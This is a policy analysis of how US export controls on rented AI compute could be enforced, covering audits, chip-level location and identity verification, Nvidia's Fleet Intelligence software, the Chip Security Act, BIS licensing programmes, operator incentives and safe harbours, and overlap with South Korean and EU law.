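An outside auditor can test the controls as well as review their documentation. One useful test is to open an account for an invented company with a Chinese parent, order more chips than the rule allows and see whether the software refuses. The auditor should also place an order with the ownership field blank, since software often handles missing data badly. For real customers, the auditor can compare the operator's entries with contracts and invoices, starting with the largest customers.

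An auditor paid by the operator has a conflict of interest too. BIS or the host government could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor, rotating auditors every few years and paying them from a common fund that operators contribute to. Auditors would still depend on the industry for their income, but no single operator could threaten to switch to another auditor.

A physical inspection reveals much more if the inspector, rather than the operator, chooses what to inspect. If 200 of an operator's 2,000 chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 30 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has about a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If 20 are missing, the chance falls to about 26%. If the operator chooses the 30, the chance can be zero. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips would have been far more informative if Nvidia had chosen which boxes to open.

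The timing of inspections matters for the same reason. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's committee version called for "periodic" inspections, which would let an operator move things before the inspectors arrived. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the point is sound. It applies even more strongly to remote access, because an operator can reassign a thousand chips to a different customer in seconds. Inspectors therefore need logs from before their visit, and the hashes that the operator deposited before it knew they were coming.

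### What the chips themselves could add

Evidence from inside the chip would be harder for an operator to alter. Ansari rates 20 such hardware-level mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. The mechanisms that would help most with a treaty between rival states turn out to be among the least mature. Those most relevant to rented chips stand roughly as follows:

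| Mechanism | What it could establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | A particular genuine chip answered a request | Available in Nvidia's software for its two newest generations |
| Location verification | Roughly where the chip is | In use with cooperative operators |
| Signed usage records | How much computing the chip did | Counters exist, but not secure ones |
| On-chip limits | The chip stops when it has used its allowance | Needs research |

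The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip, which the chip uses to sign replies that prove its identity. A serial number printed on a case is weaker evidence because anyone can copy it. A regulator also needs a record of each sale, because even a genuine serial number doesn't identify the buyer. After Bloomberg found the serial number of the rack in Shanghai, a public warranty database identified Gigabyte as the manufacturer, but Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack.

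A regulator could verify a chip's location by timing its replies to a server at a known location. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but it cannot make the signal travel faster. The check would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and used it to reply from a machine closer to the server.

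Signed usage records would need better-protected counters than those in today's chips. Ansari describes two more ambitious designs. One would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Each would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and would stop the chip when the allowance ran out. The other design would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the chip, where it could inspect everything going in and out. This design is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would reduce performance.

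On-chip limits would suit a compute quota better than the remote access rule, because a chip can count its own operations but cannot detect whether A or B sent them. It also cannot detect how many other chips B holds. Hardware could confirm that the operator's 2,000 chips are in Osaka and Tokyo and have done the reported amount of work, but the regulator would still depend on customer checks to establish who the work was for.

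### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced its monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers installed it voluntarily, and it could not disable a chip. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs considered it unlikely to stop smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline to install it.

Nvidia has since removed some of that choice. Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all non-US "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use the software to verify their chips' identity and location during BIS inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports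 that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's count, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same products. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the cryptographic check of a chip's identity works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100. It also found that Nvidia had not given a timetable for the requirement or explained how an audit would verify location.

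An operator still installs the software and could leave it off some machines. A chip's failure to report can also be evidence, if somebody compares the chips that report with those Nvidia sold. Nvidia could set a deadline, say 90 days after delivery, by which every chip must report or be seen by an inspector. Without a deadline, a complicit operator could keep claiming that the missing chips were still in their boxes.

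### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some of these checks. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the negotiators had made few changes, but the final text was not yet public and the Act had not become law.

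Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. The March version gave the department up to a year to impose this and let it choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits and location signals from the chip. Chip makers would also have to share credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. These requirements all concern where chips are, but the AI Overwatch Act, in the same package, contains provisions on remote access.

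The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to make its own software compulsory supports the claim that tracking is feasible, at least for operators that cooperate. It is still unclear how well the software would work if an operator tampered with it.

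### Cost, trade secrets and new points of attack

The costs of these safeguards vary widely. Hash chains need little more than software and a few hundred kilobytes of storage a year at the regulator, so cost is a poor reason to refuse them. Inspections need trained people in several countries, and a low threshold multiplies the number of sites they have to visit. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That figure strengthens the case for paying to locate chips, but it has little bearing on the cost of supervising chips that stay where they are and serve customers remotely.

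Operators also worry that checks will expose their customers' names and plans. An operator can limit this exposure by arranging its log entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which hashes are combined in pairs until one remains. It can then disclose a single entry and prove that the entry belongs to the deposited log. For a log of a million entries, the proof requires about 20 additional hashes and reveals none of the other customers.

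Nvidia's software is harder to defend on this point because it sends data on how heavily operators use their chips to a service that Nvidia manages, and Nvidia also runs its own cloud with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Operators might reasonably not want a competitor to see when their business is growing. Enforcing export controls would require only each chip's identity, its location and the time of the report, and an independent body could receive that data instead of Nvidia.

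Every monitoring program also gives attackers another possible way into a data centre. A flaw in software that thousands of servers share could give an intruder access to all of them. Nvidia says its program only reads data and that anyone can inspect the source code. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because attackers can read the code too. On-chip limits would be more dangerous, since someone who stole the keys might be able to stop the chips, so the limits could be abused in the same way as a remote shut-off.

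A government with a good laboratory can eventually defeat any mechanism. Ansari argues that hardware should therefore be tamper-evident, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, so that interference leaves traces even if it succeeds. That may be enough to deter a commercial operator, which would have to explain any broken seal an inspector found to BIS and to the suppliers it needs for its next order of chips.

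## Can technical controls replace licences and reports?

An operator that keeps covered companies at or below 12,000,000 TPP does not need a licence under § 744.24 to serve them. Software that reliably refuses any order above that level can therefore spare the operator a licence application. Above that level, only BIS can give permission, so software cannot replace a licence, even if it meters usage accurately.

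Licences, certifications, customer records and reports are document-based controls, which rely on legal duty and later inspection. Technical controls block or measure activity as it happens. Most duties in an export rule need both.

### The two approaches, duty by duty

| Duty | What a document does | What a technical control does | What is lost with documents alone | What is lost with technical controls alone |
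|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who may be served | A licence names the permitted customer, and a customer file records its owners | Software refuses orders that the customer's record does not allow | Staff may assign chips before anyone reads the file | Nobody has checked the record or can authorise an exception |
| Limiting quantity | A licence or contract sets the maximum TPP | Software counts chips before assigning more | The operator may discover an excess months later | The limit has no legal force, and the operator can change it |
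| Restricting purpose | The customer certifies its planned use | Usage data may reveal a different kind of job | A false certificate can go unnoticed | The data rarely show who the work is for |
| Keeping records | Contracts and ownership papers explain why staff approved a customer | Logs record each order and decision | Staff may reconstruct events from memory | The log omits the reasons for a decision |
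| Reporting | A named person signs a report and answers for it | Software sends totals daily or raises an alert | BIS learns of a problem late | BIS gets figures that nobody has explained or vouched for |
| Correcting errors | An appeal or new evidence establishes the right answer | Software applies the correction to every later order | A customer may wait weeks for service | The software repeats the same mistake |
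| Assigning blame | A law or contract makes someone responsible | Logs show which account changed a setting | It may be impossible to prove who acted | Nobody has accepted responsibility for the outcome |

Software comes closest to replacing documents when it limits quantity. A working access policy stops an engineer from giving Tenant B 800 H100s when its contract allows 757, which the contract alone does not do. The document can then be very short, since it only has to specify the limit and who may change it.

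Technical controls are least useful for assigning blame. A log can prove that someone used a particular employee's account to change B's recorded parent from Shanghai to Osaka one afternoon, but not whether the employee had seen a forged certificate or was following a sales manager's instructions. Investigators would need emails and interviews to find that out, and a legal duty to enforce against whoever was at fault.

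The two approaches depend on each other most when an error needs correcting. Suppose a clerk confuses Tenant A, the German manufacturer, with a similarly named company in Shenzhen. The software will consistently refuse every order that would take the supposedly covered companies above the threshold. Faster software would only produce more wrong refusals until someone supplied an extract from the German company register to establish the tenant's identity. The software could then apply the correction within seconds.

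### The Data Center Validated End User programme

BIS has tried to combine the two approaches. Its Data Center Validated End User programme, published on 2 October (Federal Register, 2024), let approved data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. It was open to operators in countries outside Country Group D:5 where these chips needed a licence. The operator's government also had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use.

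Applicants had to describe their controls in a security plan that covered logging and monitoring, staff access and incident handling. The plan also had to state how much computing each type of use required and, if the applicant was a cloud provider, how it managed tenants' identities and access. Applicants had to list their current and potential customers unless a law or other exceptional circumstances prevented it.

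If a committee of several US agencies approved the application, BIS would send a letter setting conditions for that data centre. The published examples included barring people who worked for entities or countries of concern, admitting US inspectors, and committing to "not provide computing power above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern". The last condition resembles the limit that BIS imposed on everyone in November 2026, although the 2024 rule left BIS to set the threshold in each letter.

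Approved data centres then had to report twice a year on their chip inventory, when the chips arrived and who received them, how they were using their computing power, and what each customer was doing with it. The first report, due on 15 July, covered January to June. If an operator gave a covered company access to 800 H100s on 1 January, BIS might not have seen it in a report for 195 days. Running the chips at 40% of peak speed, the company could have performed about 5.3 × 10^24 operations by then, more than half of a 10^25-operation training run. Operators also had to report material changes promptly, so BIS might have learned of the new tenant sooner if the operator considered it a material change.

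The 2024 rule did not require software to refuse orders automatically. An operator could have kept the commitment through an access policy or by having a manager approve each contract. BIS could have required automatic refusal in an individual letter, but the published examples give only the result the operator had to achieve.

BIS revised the programme in January 2025, before there had been much chance to see whether it worked, through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, the revision created separate "universal" and "national" authorisations, each with its own access and security conditions. BIS capped the number of chips that holders of national authorisations could receive in each country, and restricted where holders of universal authorisations could place their computing power.

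The Diffusion Rule also relied on notices to enforce its quantity limits. Under its exception for smaller purchases, a buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the annual TPP maximum, JD Supra reports, and a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more (about 202 H100s) required advance notice. These notices covered chips that companies received, so they would not have revealed when an operator rented existing chips to a new customer.

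The remote access rule abolished the data-centre Validated End User programme in November 2026. The general programme survived, as National Law Review notes, but BIS described it as applying to China and India when it created the data-centre version, so the general programme is of little use to an operator in Japan. A careful operator there can no longer earn faster approval by showing BIS its access system in advance. It can only describe that system in a licence application or use it to stay below the threshold.

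### The January 2026 conditions for H200-class chips

The January 2026 policy instead covers exports of the chips themselves to China or Macau. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS reviews applications case by case if the exporter provides the required certifications, and otherwise presumes denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security attached these conditions to remote access:

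- The exporter must confirm that no military or military-intelligence user, and no party on certain restricted lists, will get remote access.
- It must obtain from the recipient, and give to BIS, a description of the KYC procedures that will prevent such access.
- It must list the intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, including companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.
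- If the recipient rents out computing, the exporter must verify that it will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's authorisation.
- The exporter must also verify that the recipient will not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

BIS's explanation adds that the application must stipulate that the facility will "manage and limit" its customers' rented computing to prevent unauthorised access. This goes further than a promise to keep records, but it does not require automatic enforcement. The facility could limit access through software, manual approval or both, and the rule sets no maximum TPP for a remote customer.

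The facility also has to make a harder judgement than an operator applying the November rule. An ordinary Chinese retailer may be an acceptable remote user of these chips, while a Chinese military contractor is not. Both have their headquarters in China, so the facility has to look instead for military customers and ownership links that the companies may not want to disclose.

BIS was much more demanding about the chips than about the access controls. Before export, an independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory chooses the samples and must have no financial stake in any party to the transaction. BIS asks for a description of the KYC procedures. It says it will "routinely confirm" relevant certifications by any method it considers appropriate, which could include testing the procedures. But the rule does not require an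 independent tester to try to open an account as a prohibited customer.

This difference is understandable, since a laboratory can measure a chip in a day and the chip will perform the same way next year, while an access system can pass a test one day and fail the next because someone changed a setting. But that is a reason to test access systems repeatedly, and an agency willing to make exporters pay for chip tests could ask them to pay for access tests too.

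### Are access controls more precise than chip bans?

Heim and Egan argue for regulating cloud access because access controls can restrict a single customer, while a chip ban affects a whole country.

If BIS had blocked the export of the 2,000 H100s to the operator in Japan, Tenant A would have lost the 600 it rents, even though it has no connection with a covered company. An access policy has the advantage that it could cap Tenants B and C without restricting A. If BIS later raised the threshold to 20,000,000 TPP, the operator would change one number in the policy. If the operator discovered that B was working for a military programme, it could take back B's chips.

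Taking back the chips still leaves B with what it has already computed. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, which B could copy over a one-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. Withdrawal is therefore most useful early in a training run and may achieve little at the end. BIS recognised this problem in the H200 conditions by restricting transfers of trained weights. Holland & Knight notes that the November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's separate control on weights.

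The argument for precision also depends on honest operators, accurate customer records and the state's ability to supervise operators. As an invented example, suppose 100 covered companies each try to exceed the threshold at a different operator. If 90 of the operators are honest and their records correctly show the Chinese parent nine times out of ten, they will stop 81 of the companies. If supervisors later catch half of the other 19, the total rises to about 90, though the companies caught late will already have done some computing.

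That calculation is too generous because companies choose where to rent. The 19 that succeeded, or a reseller, would tell others, and the next hundred would go to the operators with weak checks. If those operators had enough spare chips, the honesty of the other operators would hardly matter. So precision depends heavily on the worst operators and their capacity. Controlling the supply of new chips is a good way to limit that capacity, which is a strong reason to keep licences for chip sales even where most operators have excellent software.

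Imperfect access controls should be compared with a chip ban that is also imperfect, because chips can be smuggled and no operator can switch off a smuggled chip by closing an account. Access controls look better in a country where operators are honest and inspectors can visit them. If an operator hides its customers, refusing to sell looks better, because BIS can stop the next shipment without proving who used the last one.

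### When it pays not to look

Liability under Section 744.24 depends on what an operator knows, so monitoring can create the evidence that makes the operator liable. Wilful blindness is no defence, but an operator that never installed monitoring software has no alerts for BIS to find.

A rough calculation shows the temptation. Renting 300 more H100s to a disguised covered company brings in about $5.3 million a year. Suppose BIS discovers one in ten such rentals and imposes a penalty of $140 million, as in its July 2025 settlement, whenever it can prove knowledge:

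- An operator that checks, finds the Chinese parent and refuses the order gives up $5.3 million.
- An operator that checks and serves the company anyway has an expected penalty of 10% × $140 million = $14 million, because its own records prove what it knew.
- An operator that avoids checking has an expected penalty of 10% × 25% × $140 million = $3.5 million, if BIS can prove knowledge in only a quarter of such cases.

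On these figures, not looking is the cheapest choice by about $1.8 million. The probabilities are guesses, and most penalties would probably be smaller, which would make not looking even more attractive. The example leaves out criminal liability, damage to reputation and the cost of running the checks.

The remote access rule's presumption of knowledge creates the opposite incentive, because an operator that will not answer its suppliers' questions may lose chip deliveries. In the example, an operator would do better to look if refusing to answer would lose it a delivery worth more than $1.8 million in profit, which is a small delivery for an expanding company.

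Earlier guidance also put some pressure on companies. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) advised semiconductor and computing companies to build BIS's red flags into their internal policies, because BIS might treat leaving them out as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. That could increase the penalty for a company that left them out, but it does not make BIS more likely to open a case.

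BIS weakened the incentive to keep good records when it announced that the older control had applied to some remote access since 2023. An operator with three years of detailed logs can now be asked to produce evidence against its own suppliers, while a competitor that deleted its logs every month has much less to hand over. Morrison Foerster lists enforcement risk among the things operators should now reassess. BIS could limit the damage by promising not to penalise past rentals that an operator discloses from its own records, at least where the operator reasonably relied on the 2009 advice.

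The presumption also benefits anyone who gives a plausible answer, even a false one. Banks have faced this problem for longer. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) describes firms that install monitoring software without confirming that the relevant transactions reach it, or that generate alerts and fail to review them in time. Its example is UBS Financial Services, which FinCEN fined $125 million in August 2026 for wilful violations involving its anti-money-laundering programme and its reports of suspicious activity. FinCEN also required an independent review of the programme and a re-examination of past transactions.

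A data centre operator's meter might fail in the same way if it included the Osaka site but not the Tokyo site. Its records would look complete to a supplier, and its daily total would stay well below the threshold while covered companies added chips in Tokyo.

### Would a safe harbour help?

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a company will escape a penalty, or receive a smaller one, if it has met certain conditions. BIS could offer one to operators with certified access controls. Neither the 2024 programme nor the H200 conditions included one. Data centres in the 2024 programme got quicker access to chips in return for their controls, but BIS could suspend or revoke their status, and they remained responsible for violations.

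The protection would most help operators that monitor carefully but still make mistakes. Suppose a detector raises 219 alarms, 19 of them real, and reviewers wrongly dismiss two of the real ones. The operator has caught 17 violators that a less careful competitor would have missed, but its files now contain two written warnings it failed to act on. Without some protection, its lawyers might sensibly advise it to turn the detector off.

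Even with a safe harbour, an operator would still have a reason not to look for disguised covered companies, because finding one would mean losing the $5.3 million order. BIS would need to keep its pressure on chip supplies or offer something valuable in return, such as faster licences.

It could also excuse too much. An operator might pass its certification, loosen the policy and later show investigators the certificate. A certifier that needed repeat business might approve weak systems. If the standard applied the threshold to each covered company separately, any certified operator could serve a hundred covered companies, each just below the threshold, and BIS would already have promised not to object.

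Most of these dangers come from protecting the certificate instead of the conduct. A narrower safe harbour could work like this:

| Event | Protection from penalties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer deceives the operator with a convincing forged ownership document | Full | The operator made the required checks |
| A trained reviewer wrongly clears an alarm and records the reasons | Full or partial | Penalising honest reviews would discourage monitoring |
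| A software fault lets a customer exceed the threshold, and the operator reports it within ten days | Partial | Prompt reports help BIS and other operators |
| The operator uses an interpretation of the threshold that it had disclosed to BIS | Full until BIS objects | BIS had a chance to correct it |
| A salesperson enters a false parent company | None for the salesperson, and none for the operator if managers ignored warnings | Certification should not protect deception |
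| Nobody reviews the alarms | None | The operator had a control only on paper |

The protection should cover only penalties for past violations. An operator that discovered a covered company was above the threshold would still have to reduce the number of chips the company uses or obtain a licence. Otherwise, a certificate would allow the company to stay above the threshold without BIS review.

BIS already has a model for choosing certifiers in its rules for the laboratories that test H200-class chips. A laboratory may not have any ownership or financial stake in the parties, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. An exporter that used a disqualified laboratory loses the more favourable review policy until it finds another. A similar rule for access controls would give operators a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier, because its disqualification would affect them too. But BIS reserved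 the right to disqualify laboratories "for any reason", which is too unpredictable for a safe harbour. Operators would want to know in advance that an arbitrary decision could not remove their protection for past conduct.

### Could BIS handle the work?

BIS forecast that the 2024 data-centre programme would lead to about ten applications, and that the January 2026 policy would lead to 100 more licence applications a year. It estimated that those 100 would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. An applicant may be able to fill in a form in that time, but could hardly trace a list of remote users to their ultimate parent companies.

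The forecasts leave out the time officials need to review an application, visit a data centre or consult other agencies, even though that time is the scarce resource. Operators that were already above the threshold all face the same February deadline, so their applications will arrive close together. For each one, officials will have to judge the customer, its purpose and the operator's safeguards, and software can do little of that work.

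Software could make the resulting licences easier to supervise. For example, BIS might permit one named customer to hold up to 20,000,000 TPP for a year and require the operator's access policy to block anything above that. Officials would then have one number to check. If the licence only required the operator to prevent misuse, officials would have to decide what counted as misuse after every complaint.

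Automated reports could relieve BIS or overload it, depending on who sorts them. Suppose 200 operators each send a daily TPP total for 25 covered corporate groups. BIS would receive 5,000 figures a day, or about 1.8 million a year. A computer could compare them with the limits in seconds. But if 0.5% appeared to exceed a limit because of errors or jobs moving between sites, officials would have 25 cases to examine every day. At two hours each, that is 50 hours of work a day, or full-time work for about seven people.

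If operators had to investigate first and attach an explanation, and BIS's software could close four-fifths of the cases, one or two officials could handle the remaining five. BIS would also need to examine a random sample of the closed cases, since a dishonest operator would soon learn which explanations the software accepted.

Half-yearly written reports seem to need less staff time by comparison. If 200 operators each filed two a year, at four hours per report, the work would take 1,600 hours a year, or roughly one full-time post. But a large public cloud with 10,000 customers might submit 10,000 descriptions of use, which would take 167 hours to read at a minute each. Officials would probably skim them, and would still learn of an excess up to six months late.

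Banking regulators are trying to get fewer and better reports. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal that refines the requirements for banks' compliance programmes, in line with the Treasury Secretary's aim of letting banks give lower risks less attention. The article argues that the proposal should be judged by whether it leads to more targeted reports and helps investigators disrupt crime, and warns that the reforms will need more staff. BIS would face the same staffing constraint, so it would do better to ask for brief reports of unexplained excesses, ownership changes and failed meters, and leave the complete logs with the operators until an inspector asks for them.

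## What happens when several countries' laws apply to the same access?

A BIS licence grants permission only under US law. The data centre, the user and the user's employer may be in three different countries, each with its own rules on exports, privacy and employment. In a paper for the Korea Economic Institute of America, ChangHee Kim argues that one act of access can create liability under both US and South Korean export controls, or fall under neither. For example, an engineer at a South Korean chip designer might log in to a cluster in Virginia.

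### The engineer's login

According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, a deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If the engineer works at her firm's US office and the operator shows her controlled design documents, the operator has exported them to South Korea, even though they stay in the United States. If she were in Seoul, sending her the documents would be an ordinary export. BIS says that releasing object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs, does not count as a deemed export.

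Renting chips releases neither technology nor source code, so the login alone is not a deemed export. Even sharing documents about advanced chips might not need a licence. The June 2026 text of *Regional stability*, part of the EAR in the government's online eCFR, excludes deemed exports from the main licence requirements for those chips and the related technology. For the methods used to make the newest transistors, however, the exclusion does not cover most people whose latest citizenship or permanent residency is in certain countries, including China. The engineer could therefore read a file about those methods that a Chinese colleague could not open without authorisation.

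South Korea requires licences for "strategic items", which are goods, software and technology that could help make or deliver weapons. Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) describes the rules in force since 1 September 2026. An exporter must identify the purchaser and end user before applying for a licence, and must stop a shipment if the transaction may no longer match the licence. Breaking a licence condition can lead to up to five years in prison. The Foreign Trade Act also covers technology that a Korean company passes to a foreigner, even outside Korea.

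The same engineer can therefore end up in any of these positions:

| What she does | US export controls | South Korean export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an uncontrolled program on the Virginia cluster | No export to her | No controlled item leaves Korea |
| Reads the operator's controlled documents at the US office | Deemed export to South Korea, possibly without a licence requirement | No transfer from Korea |
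| Uploads her firm's controlled design from Seoul | No export unless someone releases it to a foreign person or sends it abroad | Transfer out of Korea |
| Shows that design to a Chinese colleague at the US office | Deemed export to China | Transfer to a foreigner |

Kim is right on both counts, since the first row falls under neither regime and the last falls under both. But the overlap comes from the design file, and would exist even if she had emailed the file without using any chips. The gap concerns computing power. It does little harm when the user is an allied engineer, but matters more when the user is a Beijing company, which the remote access rule does not prevent from renting the same machines in Virginia.

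The two countries also set different thresholds for advanced chips. Yulchon gives South Korea's as a TPP of 6,000, compared with 4,800 in the United States, which also controls some less powerful chips based on their performance per unit of chip area. An operator in Seoul with 2,500 chips rated at 5,000 TPP each would have 12,500,000 TPP, enough to exceed the remote access threshold if covered companies used them all. If the operator's software recorded only chips on the Korean list, its total would be zero.

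### Computing power and personal data

Kim contrasts export controls with data protection law, which already treats some access as a transfer. Under the European Union's privacy law, a Paris company transfers personal data to India when a technician at an Indian support company views its customer records, even though the records stay on a server in Paris. Under guidelines that the European Data Protection Board adopted in 2023, there is no transfer if the Paris company's own employee opens the records on a business trip to India, because no second organisation has received them.

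The remote access rule is similar in one respect, since a German manufacturer does not become a covered company when an employee works from a Shanghai hotel.

The analogy is weaker for what the user receives. A technician who sees a record for ten seconds may keep a copy of the information, while someone who rents a chip for ten seconds gets almost nothing of strategic value. Computing power matters in large amounts, and a law that treated every remote login as an export would cover students running homework on one chip. Export law therefore needs a measure of quantity, such as TPP or Kim's compute quota, which data protection law does not provide.

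A customer may also bring its own program and data to the cluster and take away a model it designed. The operator has provided the computing, much as a foundry casts a customer's part. Access resembles a transfer of data much more closely when the operator supplies something the customer could keep, such as model weights or unpublished technical instructions. A sensible reform would treat first access to such material as a transfer, but regulate chip rental by the amount rented.

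### A joint US-South Korean system

Kim proposes a joint working group that would agree on how data centres monitor computing, how long they keep access logs, and which APIs (interfaces that let one program use another) are high-risk. The United States and South Korea would write compute quotas into their licences, with different ceilings for public research institutions and for commercial or state-affiliated users. Allied countries would get higher ceilings, and the two governments would jointly monitor sensitive concentrations of computing power. Kim also wants guidance on when cloud or API access counts as a "release" under the deemed-export rule.

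A common log format would help a company that operates in both countries. The company could record each customer's corporate group, the chips it held and when it held them, then apply each country's thresholds to the same entries. This would also handle the 5,000-TPP chips that one government counts and the other ignores. South Korea already uses a computing threshold in another field. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets risk-management duties for systems at or above 10^26 operations.

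The AI Diffusion Rule is a precedent for treating allies more generously. According to KWM, a law firm, companies based in the most trusted countries could receive chips under an exception if they certified that they would not pass them to prohibited users or rent them out for certain kinds of training. Shipments above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, required a certification to BIS before export. The United States never enforced the rule. In March 2026, the Commerce Department circulated a draft that would have required licences for AI chip exports almost everywhere, then withdrew it on 13 March. Kim sees this episode as a reason for a durable bilateral arrangement, but a South Korean official could equally conclude that Washington might not keep to one.

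Existing US regulations contain a more modest model. The United States waives one licence requirement for certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment if the country it comes from has equivalent controls. eCFR defines "equivalent" as having the item on the national control list and applying the same licence review policy. BIS could offer a similar waiver to operators in countries that adopt their own limit on remote access. South Korea's higher TPP threshold would be a problem under such a strict definition, so the US and South Korean governments would first have to align their lists or agree to accept the difference.

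Sharing the logs would be harder than designing them, because they contain trade secrets and the personal data of everyone who logs in, and police forces are often reluctant to share evidence even with friendly governments. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the chip-diversion allegations, in February 2025. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that Singapore learned of BIS's interest only around June. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, she says that Singapore then got very little information from the US server maker Supermicro, and told the US authorities so. A working group could at least name one office in each country to receive requests for information and set a deadline for replies.

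Higher ceilings would also attract users who should not have them. A covered company could fund a project at a Seoul university and use the university's allowance, so the university would need the same checks as a commercial tenant on who benefits from the computing. This risk may grow if more computing moves to South Korea. *South Korea's AI hub hopes rise* (Lee, 2026) suggests that the new US licence requirements for five other countries could strengthen South Korea as a regional computing hub, although its electricity supply is limited. If Chinese demand moved there too, the Secretary of Commerce could add South Korea to the countries covered, which gives Seoul a practical reason to cooperate beforehand.

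### Nationality and authorisation

The remote access rule gives operators no reason to check nationality, as Kim proposes, but citizenship does matter under the deemed-export rule. Even so, a policy that refuses anyone born in China would misapply that rule.

The deemed-export rule does not apply to naturalised US citizens or permanent residents. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes, citing the immigration statute, that certain protected people, including refugees, are also exempt. For everyone else, the country of export is normally determined by the person's latest citizenship or permanent residency. If the engineer was born in China and later became a South Korean citizen, the EAR would treat a release to her as an export to South Korea. BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties only if her status is uncertain.

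Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the US arms regulations, by contrast, count every country where a person holds or has held citizenship, as well as permanent residency. A single "nationality" field would therefore be wrong under at least one set of rules for anyone who has changed citizenship.

Employers have faced legal trouble for applying export controls too strictly. US law bans hiring discrimination based on citizenship status against citizens, refugees and most permanent residents, among others. In 2018, the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after it misread the arms regulations and restricted a project to US citizens. In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that, among other things, it had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport during its export checks. The department published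 guidance at the same time, advising employers to keep export checks separate from checks on whether a new employee may work in the United States.

A better policy would look for authorisation:

1. If the request involves no controlled technology or source code, skip the personal check.
2. If compliance staff have recorded that the user is a US person, permit the request unless another restriction applies.
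3. If the user is a foreign person, permit it if a current licence, exception or finding that no licence is needed covers both the user and the item.
4. Otherwise, hold the request for a compliance officer.

The decision point would receive only a yes or no, an item number and an expiry date, and would not need the user's birthplace or passport. Employers already have some of this information. According to New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, an employer petitioning for certain work visas must certify whether the worker will need a licence to receive controlled technology. The employer could record that finding in its access system and update it when the worker changes projects.

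Whoever makes the finding still has to consider citizenship, and could do so unfairly, for instance by taking three weeks over Chinese applicants and a day over French ones. Such a pattern is easier to detect if one office makes all the findings than if every project manager writes a separate rule. Data centre operators should also be careful about imposing nationality filters on their tenants' staff. As the employer, the tenant could face a discrimination complaint if it took an engineer off a project because the operator had refused her an account.

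### Malaysia and Singapore

Much of the rented computing that worries the US government is in countries with no comparable rule. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for US chips to leave the country, but this does not affect rental. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported in November 2026 that data centres did not have to disclose their end users, although people in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market.

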